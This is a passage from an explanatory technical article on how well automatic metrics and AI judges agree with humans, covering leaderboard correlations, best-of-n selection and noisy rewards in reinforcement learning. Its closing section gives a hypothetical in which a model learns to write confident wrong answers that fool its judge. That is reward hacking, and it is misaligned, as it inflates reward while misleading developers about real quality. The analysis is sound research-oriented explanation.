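Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, most metrics scored a weak system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Reporting only the 0.97 would hide a real failure of the metrics.

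The correlation between metrics and human scores seems to become erratic when it is calculated over a small group of systems with similar scores, whether those systems are good or bad. The 2019 results had suggested that metrics fail on strong systems. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the organisers dropped weaker systems, and it was near zero or negative for the best four. Mathur and colleagues then calculated correlations for every group of four consecutively ranked systems and found that they were just as erratic among weak systems. For German to English, BLEU had a perfect correlation with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth and a perfect negative one for the top four, although the two groups differed by only one system.

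Mathur and colleagues also examined pairs of systems, because researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. Most papers at the time reported improvements of one or two BLEU points. Across 1,362 pairs, human raters found a real improvement only about half the time when BLEU scores differed by that much. Even when the scores differed by three to five points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of pairs.

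### Restricting τ to close pairs

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) proposed calculating τ only on pairs of summarization systems whose automatic scores differ by less than a chosen amount. To choose the amount for ROUGE, a metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary, they surveyed recent papers and found an average improvement of 0.5 points over earlier systems.

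Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE's τ with human ratings was 0.45 in a collection of 16 systems and 0.73 in one of 25. On pairs less than 0.5 points apart, it was 0.08 and 0.0, so ROUGE was little or no better than chance at the comparisons researchers were using it for. In the smaller collection, the τ of BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

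These figures are imprecise. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so a fifth of the pairs is only 24. If a metric guessed at random on 24 independent pairs, its τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a measured value of 0.08 is consistent with either no skill or moderate skill. The human rankings were also unstable. Rankings based on two random sets of 100 documents agreed with a τ of at most about 0.85, and the disagreements probably mostly involved close pairs.

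Scoring more summaries removes only some of the error. Human raters judged 100 summaries from each system, but a metric can score summaries of all 11,490 documents in the test set. Deutsch and colleagues found that doing so cut the variance of the metrics' system scores by about 99% and made the resulting system rankings almost constant. Any remaining disagreement with the human rankings must come from bias in the metric or noise in the human ratings.

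Deutsch and colleagues add that a metric with a moderately positive τ can still help a field improve. Many small increases in the metric don't reflect real improvements, but quality rises on average. This is more reassuring for a field making hundreds of changes over several years than for a developer deciding on one.

### Two points on AlpacaEval

AI judges show the same pattern. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) applied the close-pair measure to eight automatic leaderboards, using Arena's ranking as the human reference. More than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on comparisons between responses, had reported only AlpacaEval results, with a typical improvement of about two points.

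| Leaderboard | τ, all pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.87 means that 93% of pairs are in the same order as the human ranking, while 0.20 means 60%. A two-point lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval therefore predicts which model humans rank higher only slightly better than chance. Length control, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, raised τ over all pairs but not over close ones. On MT-Bench, τ fell from 0.79 over all pairs to 0.35 over close ones. MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, and papers typically report gains of about half a point.

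Part of the fall is unavoidable because Xu and colleagues counted every pair of models with similar leaderboard scores, including pairs that Arena's voters could barely separate. Even a perfect judge would often rank those pairs differently from the voters.

Gao and colleagues removed this problem by dropping every pair of systems whose 95% confidence intervals on Arena overlapped. They also defined closeness by the human ratings instead of the judge's scores. Agreement on the remaining pairs still fell sharply as the gap narrowed, for almost every judge and method, so noise in the human ranking can't explain the whole decline. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, τ dropped from around 0.75 to around 0.5 for pairs up to about 40 Arena points apart. At a gap of 40 points, voters prefer the better system about 56% of the time.

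Which of the two definitions of closeness to use depends on the question. A developer who sees a two-point gain on AlpacaEval wants to know how likely the gain is to be real, and should look at pairs of models with similar judge scores, as Xu and colleagues did. Someone designing a leaderboard wants to know whether it would detect a real improvement of a given size, and should look at pairs with similar human ratings, as Gao and colleagues did.

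### What a fixed opponent does to close pairs

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every system with one reference model. Xu and colleagues point out that this fails if the reference is much stronger than the systems being compared. Two weak systems that always lose to it both have a win rate of zero, even if one is clearly better.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same difference in strength between two systems produces a smaller difference in win rate when the reference is much stronger than both. If system A is exactly as strong as the reference and system B leads A by 0.1, A wins 50% of its comparisons and B wins 52.5%. If the reference is so strong that A wins only 5%, B wins 5.5%. The random scatter in the win rates also shrinks, but by less, so B's lead is harder to detect. The number of prompts needed to detect it is proportional to 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is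 the win rate against the reference, and is about five times as large at 5% as at 50%.

Testing whether B beats A takes fewer verdicts when the two are compared directly than when each is compared with a third model, even a well-matched one. A direct comparison uses every verdict to estimate one win rate, which is tested against 50%, while the indirect method splits the verdicts evenly between two noisy win rates and subtracts one from the other. If the verdicts are independent, the indirect method needs four times as many to reach the same precision.

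Xu and colleagues found that the choice of reference matters even when people are the judges. They ranked 64 models from a set of 55,000 Arena votes, using only the votes that involved one chosen reference. Depending on the reference, τ with Arena's own ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. Each ranking uses only a fraction of the votes, so some of the disagreement is sampling noise. But noise doesn't explain why the worst reference was GPT-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval's official reference, which had the most votes of any model tested. Rankings based on it agreed poorly with Arena's on weaker models, but agreed better than those based on any other reference on models of similar quality to it.

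The effect was less clear with AI judges. Xu and colleagues re-ran AlpacaEval with 20 different references and found no reliable rule for choosing one, and all 20 gave low agreement on pairs of systems close in quality. Gao and colleagues found that for most strong judges, a single reference produced about the same overall τ as comparing every pair. A high overall τ therefore doesn't show that the reference suits the systems a developer cares about.

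WildBench, another automatic leaderboard, averages the results from three references of different strengths. On pairs less than two points apart, its τ was 0.46, while the individual references gave −0.43, −0.33 and 0. This is encouraging but very uncertain, because only 11 pairs of systems were that close on the combined score, and WildBench ordered eight of them correctly. Using three references also requires three times as many verdicts. When Xu and colleagues split AlpacaEval's usual number of verdicts among several references, results on close pairs did not consistently improve.

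### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to close pairs. Judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and they often disagree with individual human votes, but both problems occur mostly on close pairs, where people also disagree with each other. They argue that these errors have little effect on a full ranking, so measures that count every pair equally can make a good judge look bad.

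The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If one item leads another by Δ, the odds that it wins are e^Δ to 1. A lead of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, so a verdict for the weaker item is almost as likely as one for the stronger and barely affects the fitted strengths. A lead of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, so a verdict for the weaker item is strong evidence that something is wrong with the judge, and repeated errors like this distort the ranking.

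One test of this idea used simulated judges that all matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where they made their errors. Judges whose errors were concentrated on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than judges whose errors were spread evenly, despite doing better on pairs close in quality.

Six small language models then ranked 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand and 200 student essays by quality. Each model judged each of its pairs in both orders. The table shows results for four of the models on the school texts.

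| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Spearman's ρ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4-nano was the most consistent of the four judges on close pairs but ranked the texts worse than two of the others. Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on 91% of the closest pairs, almost always choosing whichever text came first, yet its ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.90 for distant pairs and a statistically insignificant 0.25 for close pairs.

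Twelve results from six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect for close pairs. The models also ranked texts rather than the systems that wrote them. A system's leaderboard position is based on an average of many verdicts on different prompts, so errors in it may behave differently. But the same reasoning applies to systems, because errors between neighbours have little effect on an overall τ. If a judge ranks 20 systems and swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, it gets ten of 190 pairs wrong and τ is still 0.89.

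Brocai and Becker and Xu and colleagues therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what the ranking is for. In the ranking of 20 systems with neighbours swapped, someone looking for the best five finds four of them and the sixth-best. But if ten developers, one from each swapped pair, want to know whether their system beats the other in the pair, they all get the wrong answer.

Their reply holds when a broad ordering is enough. A company that wants to cut 60 models to a shortlist, or a researcher who wants to know roughly where a new model stands, can use a judge that is very poor at comparing close pairs. Rejecting a judge for these uses because it often contradicts itself would be a mistake if it does so only on pairs that hardly differ.

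A high ranking correlation does not hold when the only models being compared are close in quality. A developer comparing two training recipes, or successive versions of a model, has no pairs with a large quality gap to raise the correlation. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of closely matched top models, and that they will matter more as judges improve.

Using more prompts averages out a judge's random errors on close pairs, but not errors caused by a shortcut such as favouring length. Brocai and Becker say that a judge that uses length to break ties in close pairs is much better than one that makes the same mistake on distant pairs. That is correct for a full ranking, but if one training recipe happens to produce longer answers, the judge will favour that recipe whether or not its answers are better.

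Two versions of the same model may be easier to compare than two unrelated models with the same quality gap. They often share a style, so a judge's bias toward that style would help both equally. But Xu and colleagues note that when two models give very similar answers, the judge may have no sound basis for choosing. The close pairs in these studies come from public leaderboards, where systems with similar scores are often unrelated, so the studies' τ may be higher or lower than it would be for successive versions of one model.

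Deutsch and colleagues suggest focusing human evaluation on direct comparisons between similar systems, where automatic scores are weakest. This can take few enough votes to be practical. For two systems 40 Arena points apart, about 200 decisive human votes would put the better one ahead 95% of the time.

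## Can a judge that ranks models well pick the best of several answers?

In best-of-*n* selection, a developer generates *n* responses to one prompt, has a judge score them and keeps the one with the highest score. This can improve a model's answers without retraining the model. A judge's random errors on different prompts offset each other on a leaderboard, but not in best-of-*n* selection, because a poor choice on one prompt doesn't improve the answer chosen for another.

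Best-of-*n* selection therefore needs within-prompt agreement, or how well the judge orders responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation between judge and human scores can be a poor measure of this agreement. Suppose a judge scores three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one.

| Response | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Easy 3 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 | Hard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 88 | 90 | 92 | 38 | 40 | 42 |
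| Judge score | 92 | 90 | 88 | 42 | 40 | 38 |

The overall correlation is 0.99, but the judge picks the worst response to each prompt. It correctly gives lower scores to responses to the hard prompt, which raises the correlation but doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

### Prompt means and deviations

Every score can be split into two parts:

score = prompt mean + deviation.

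The prompt mean is the average score of all the responses to that prompt, and the deviation is how far one response lies above or below it. Anything that raises or lowers all the responses together, such as the prompt's difficulty, changes only the mean. The judge's choice depends only on the deviations, but the overall correlation combines both parts:

overall *r* = √(*B*₁ × *B*₂) × *r*(means) + √(*W*₁ × *W*₂) × *r*(within).

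*B*₁ is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and *W*₁ is the share within prompts. *B*₂ and *W*₂ are the same shares for the reference scores. This is Robinson's formula with prompts in place of systems.

Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.47 but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 in the study of 5,000 Arena prompts with four responses each. With *B*₁ at 74% and *B*₂ at 81%, the formula attributes 0.41 of the overall correlation to the prompt means and 0.06 to the deviations. A judge that ordered each prompt's responses at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

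### Recovery

Landesberg measures the value of the judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance, 100% for a perfect one and negative for one worse than chance. In one of Landesberg's examples, four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that picked the second-best response would have a recovery of −27%.

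Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, *r*(within), in an idealised case where judge scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution and there are no ties. On average, the highest of *n* judge scores is then as many standard deviations above its mean as the best response's quality is above the mean quality. But the response with the highest judge score is expected to be only *r*(within) times as far above the mean quality as the best response, so the judge captures that share of the possible gain, whatever *n* is.

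Landesberg's judge had a recovery of 21.0%, slightly below the 27% that the idealised case predicts. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

A judge can perform this poorly on responses from systems that it ranks well. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) had already used what appear to be the same responses to rank the four systems in the best-of-4 test and a fifth that gave deliberately bad answers. Raw scores from a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, put 90.9% of system pairs in the same order as the reference scores, averaged over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts. The four pairs that included the bad system were easy, but even if the judge got all of those right, it must have ordered at least 85% of the other six pairs correctly.

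### Where the reference scores come from

The reference scores in the 5,000-prompt study appear to come from GPT-5, not from people. Landesberg takes them from an earlier dataset, and Landesberg and Narayan explain that GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100. The 21% recovery is therefore a share of the possible gain in GPT-5's ratings, and people might have preferred different responses.

The reference scores also contain noise. GPT-5 scored each response once, at a temperature setting that makes its output vary between runs. Some of the "best" responses may have scored too high by chance, which would make the possible gain look too large and recovery look too small.

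The two papers list different models as the judge. Landesberg and Narayan name GPT-4.1-nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5, while Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 that supplied the reference scores. Other results in Landesberg's paper fit GPT-4.1-nano better. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with scores from GPT-5.2, close to the main results. GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% in a separate test on 40 prompts, so the 21% recovery may be the result for a small, cheap judge.

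Recovery was also low in a test whose reference scores did not depend on an AI's opinion. Landesberg used 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, marked correct or incorrect. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer here because prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in the reference scores.

### Better judges and easier choices

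Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the Arena prompts. A tie here means the judge gave two responses to the same prompt the same score.

| Judge | Overall *r* | Within-prompt *r* | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
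| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation for every judge, but the overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. The overall correlation may therefore be a reasonable way to compare judges on the same responses, even though it overstates how well each one chooses between answers. GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5, which supplied the reference scores.

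Overall correlations from different sets of responses are much harder to compare. When Landesberg included each prompt's deliberately bad response in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had not improved. It correctly ordered 98.2% of untied pairs that contained a deliberately bad response, but still only 67.6% of the other untied pairs.

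Very weak responses inflate even a within-prompt measure, just as very weak systems inflate a ranking correlation. A developer who uses a judge to pick among four competent answers needs to test it on sets of four competent answers.

### Ties

In the main test, the judge gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied on 16%. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the judge's top score on 99% of prompts. The judge could still rule out low-scoring responses, but it had to choose at random among those tied for the top score.

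The judge gave competent answers to the same prompt the same few scores, and this seems to be a bigger problem than the coarseness of its scores overall. Landesberg blames the coarseness, since the judge used only about 20 different values. But in Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

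Breaking ties doesn't help much unless the judge's scores contain more information about which response is better. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, with five times as much scoring. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close gave most of the benefit with less scoring.

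### Why pairwise judging helped in one test but not another

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly nearly eliminates ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses, treating each pair as a best-of-2 choice.

| Method | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores did not. Direct comparison gave a verdict on nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier.

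The improvement disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test, which compared each model's separate scores with its own direct comparisons. Separate scoring took four judge calls per prompt, while comparing every pair took six. In the pairwise method, the judge's choice was the response with the most wins.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all pairs | Extra tokens for all pairs |
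|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 140% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 106% |

A model's cost depends on how many tokens, or pieces of text, it processes. When the judge was limited to four of the six comparisons, to bring the cost closer to that of separate scoring, recovery was 14.5% and 73.2%, still lower than with separate scoring.

Landesberg concludes that forcing the judge to choose helps only if its comparisons are accurate enough. GPT-5's separate scores already captured most of the possible gain, so comparisons could add little. Position bias may also have contributed, since six calls cover each pair in only one order.

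The best-of-2 result may also overstate the benefit of comparisons. If GPT-4.1-nano produced the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, part of the rise from 21% to 61% came from using a better judge. The best-of-4 test avoids this problem but covered few prompts. It suggests that developers shouldn't assume comparisons will help, but it doesn't show that they are generally worse than separate scores.

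### Why rescaling the scores can't change the choice

Converting a judge's scores to match human scores more closely doesn't change which response it picks, as long as the conversion keeps the scores in the same order. For example, if the judge gives three responses 70, 80 and 85, and the conversion turns these into 40, 75 and 90, the third response still has the highest score.

Overall correlation can improve even if no responses change order, because it also depends on the spacing between scores. Landesberg fitted a non-decreasing curve to each of the five judges' scores, which raised their overall correlation by 23% on average, while recovery changed by −0.3 percentage points. Such a curve can't reverse the order of two responses, though any flat sections may create new ties.

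A conversion that uses other information can change the order, but doesn't always improve it. When Landesberg's conversion also used response length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of untied pairs in the correct order fell by 3.7 points.

Correcting a judge's average bias for or against a system, as prediction-powered inference does, doesn't help the judge pick the best of that system's responses. Adding ten points to every response's score can correct the system's place on a leaderboard, but the same response will still have the highest score.

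### Different systems and repeated samples

The candidates in best-of-*n* selection can come from several systems or from one system that answers the same prompt several times. Ranking systems well helps a judge only when the candidates come from several systems.

Suppose that prompts account for 75% of the variance in quality, systems for 5% and the remainder for 20%. Suppose also that a judge scores every answer at the average quality of the system that produced it. This judge would rank the systems perfectly. If the candidates came from different systems, its within-prompt correlation would be √(5/25), or about 0.45, and in the idealised case it would capture 45% of the possible gain. The developer could do equally well without a judge by always using the best system. If all the candidates came from one system, the judge would give them the same score and capture none of the gain.

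Landesberg's main test falls between these cases. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four responses, two of them with identical instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The judge therefore had few differences between systems to rely on.

In a small pilot, Landesberg used Llama 3.3 70B to write all four responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.2 to provide the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.29. The judge picked the best response 27.4% of the time, and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot's 24 prompts are too few to estimate recovery reliably, but the results show that the overall correlation can be high even when one model writes every response.

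### Choosing among ten samples

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested repeated samples on a much larger scale. Eight models each answered mathematics, programming or instruction-following prompts ten times. They produced one answer with greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, and the other nine with some randomness. Ten AI judges then tried to pick the best answer.

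Greedy answers were better than random samples on average, so Zhou and colleagues measured each judge's gain over the greedy answer. A gain of 1 means the judge always picked the best of the ten answers, and a negative gain means the developer would have done better using the greedy answer. The last column of the table converts their average gains into approximate recovery over random choice.

| Judge | Gain over greedy answer | Approximate recovery |
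|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

These recoveries are in the same range as Landesberg's main results, even though most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. A judge can also beat random choice and still pick worse answers than a single greedy one, as Prometheus-2 7B did.

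The two Skywork judges differed by only four percentage points in accuracy on RewardBench, but the larger one was much better at choosing among samples. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Ten samples from one model usually have a similar style, so the judge has to assess their content.

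Nearly all the judges helped most with following instructions and less with mathematics, and most made programming answers worse. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among the samples.

Comparing pairs usually worked better than scoring answers separately, unlike in Landesberg's best-of-4 test. One likely reason is that the separate scores ran only from 1 to 5 and the judges were lenient, so many answers tied for first place. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons, instead of ten separate scores.

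### Larger gains with a rubric

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had two small models answer 400 medical and scientific questions, and each of two judges picked the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers from the same model. The chosen answer scored higher on average than a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of answers. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 points with 40.

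In the idealised case, the best of 40 samples is on average about 2.1 times as far above the mean as the best of four, so a judge that recovers a constant share of the possible gain should gain 2.1 times as much. The actual gain was 2.2 times as large. A judge that recovers only a modest share of the possible gain can therefore still be useful if there are many samples and they vary widely.

The judges also had more help than those in the other studies, because they could read a rubric for each question listing what a good answer should contain. Another AI model then graded the chosen answers with the same rubric. The experiment shows that judges can find answers that satisfy a rubric, but people might not prefer those answers, and many prompts don't come with a rubric.

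### Do benchmarks predict which judge will choose best?

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark for reward models, predicts success at best-of-*n* selection well. Reward models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected. The correlation was strongest for the part of the benchmark that tests factual accuracy. It was weaker for some tasks, including one on following precise instructions. This correlation helps identify which reward models are likely to choose better answers, but it doesn't measure how much of the possible gain they capture.

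Results are much weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models match individual users. The ρ between how reward models ranked on a benchmark and how they ranked at best-of-*n* selection was 0.09 for two benchmarks and 0.26 for the third. All three values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests the test ranked only six reward models. With so few, even a ρ of 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

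## Does judge error average out when its scores train a model?

In best-of-*n* selection, a judge's mistake affects one answer. In training, thousands of scores update the same model, so random mistakes on different prompts can offset each other, much as they do on a leaderboard. But training also changes the responses being judged. If the judge has a weakness, the model can learn to write responses that exploit it, which makes the resulting mistakes more common.

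### Two ways to train on a judge's verdicts

One method uses preference pairs, in which a person or an AI judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers can train a model directly on these choices, or use them to train a reward model that scores new responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, using responses in place of systems. Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

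The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

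Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

The table shows two judges scoring the same four responses. The second judge is 20 points harsher on this prompt.

| Response | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's score | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
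| Score minus mean | −15 | −5 | +5 | +15 | |
| Second judge's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Score minus mean | −15 | −5 | +5 | +15 | |

Both judges give the model the same training signal. As in best-of-*n* selection, only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so correcting the judge's average bias for or against the model has no effect on training.

If the judge gives all four responses the same score, every advantage is zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for training that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the combined reward ranks the responses exactly as the test alone would.

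Zhang and colleagues therefore track both the share of tied pairs within groups and the share of groups in which every response ties. A group with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 has ties in half its pairs but still provides a training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that signal as strong as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 100, so if the extra point was a judging error, the model learns the error as strongly as it would learn a large real difference.

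### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a judge marks answers right (1) or wrong (0) and is correct with probability *a*, whatever the answer contains. A right answer's expected reward is then 2*a* − 1 higher than a wrong one's. Random errors shrink a win rate's distance from 50% by the same factor. If the two kinds of error have different rates, the factor is Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

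*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects GRPO. The trained model moves towards right answers if J is positive, however small J is, drifts if J is 0, and moves towards wrong answers if J is negative. In the paper's idealized setting, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point as training with a J of 1.

The experimenters tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 programming problems. They ran tests to check whether each program was correct, then randomly corrupted the results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

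| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A judge with 65% accuracy and equal error rates would have a J of 0.3. The model still learned from rewards this noisy, but it gained only 1.8 to 3.2 points, compared with 8 points in the same time with perfect rewards. At the same J, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the runs with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

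Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses on another set of programming problems. They sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses, counting passes as failures and failures as passes. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with a reversal rate of *p* the average signal is 1 − 2*p* times the original. With perfect rewards, Qwen3 8B's average score on held-out problems rose from 0.49 to 0.89. The final score was within one point of that when *p* was 20%, two points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%. These results are imprecise because there were only 90 held-out problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

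Errors on individual responses did more harm than errors that reversed whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of single responses 10% of the time, Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they reversed whole groups equally often. Group-level noise either preserves or reverses everything the model learns from a group, whereas an error on one response shifts the group's mean and scrambles the order of its responses. Most of the comparisons between types of noise used only one or two runs each. Still, real judges make mistakes on individual responses, so the group results may be too optimistic.

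*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting point, and found that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the loss is permanent with such a penalty, because training settles where the weakened reward balances the pull.

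Improvement on a benchmark doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have been trained on the benchmark, since it can often complete the problems when given only the first 60%. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

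### When the same mistake comes back every time

The random-error experiments usually draw new errors each time a prompt appears in training, but Han and Kim's AI judges mostly repeated their verdicts. When a prompt is repeated in training, an AI judge will therefore often make the same error again.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied persistent errors by training a model on wrong answer keys. Earlier researchers had treated every answer in their starting dataset as wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% were correct and removed them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest was 8–10% less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even when only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

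Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced the wrong answers used as keys, so it could easily reproduce them. During training, it earned more than twice as much reward on the wrong keys as on the correct ones. An AI judge might cause the same problem if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model and therefore accepts them.

Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset used to train models to write database queries and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. A method meant to correct for random reward errors did not reliably help, even on the mathematics problems, where Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

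These results are consistent with the experiments with random flips, because more training averages out errors that change each time but reinforces errors that stay the same.

### How 95% agreement can fall to 55%

A judge's errors can also become more frequent during training. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept wrong answers written in a confident tone. At first, half of the model's answers are right, and it writes 10% of both its right and wrong answers confidently. Confident wrong answers then make up 5% of the total, so the judge agrees with human experts on the other 95%.

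A confident answer always gets the reward, while a plain one gets it only half the time, so training makes confident answers more common. Suppose training changes the model's tone much more easily than it increases the number of problems the model solves, so that its share of right answers stays at 50%.

| Confident answers | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | Agreement on current answers | Agreement on the original test set |
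|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 55% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 55% | 95% |

The reward rises by 40 points, but the answers don't improve. The judge still agrees with the experts on 95% of the original test set because those answers haven't changed. A judge with 5% random errors would also start at 95% agreement, but it would stay there during training, and the model would receive a training signal at 90% of its full strength.

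A real model would probably also solve more problems, since right answers earn the reward even when they don't sound confident. But hard prompts would mostly train it to sound confident, because when every response in a group is wrong, only the confident ones can earn a reward.

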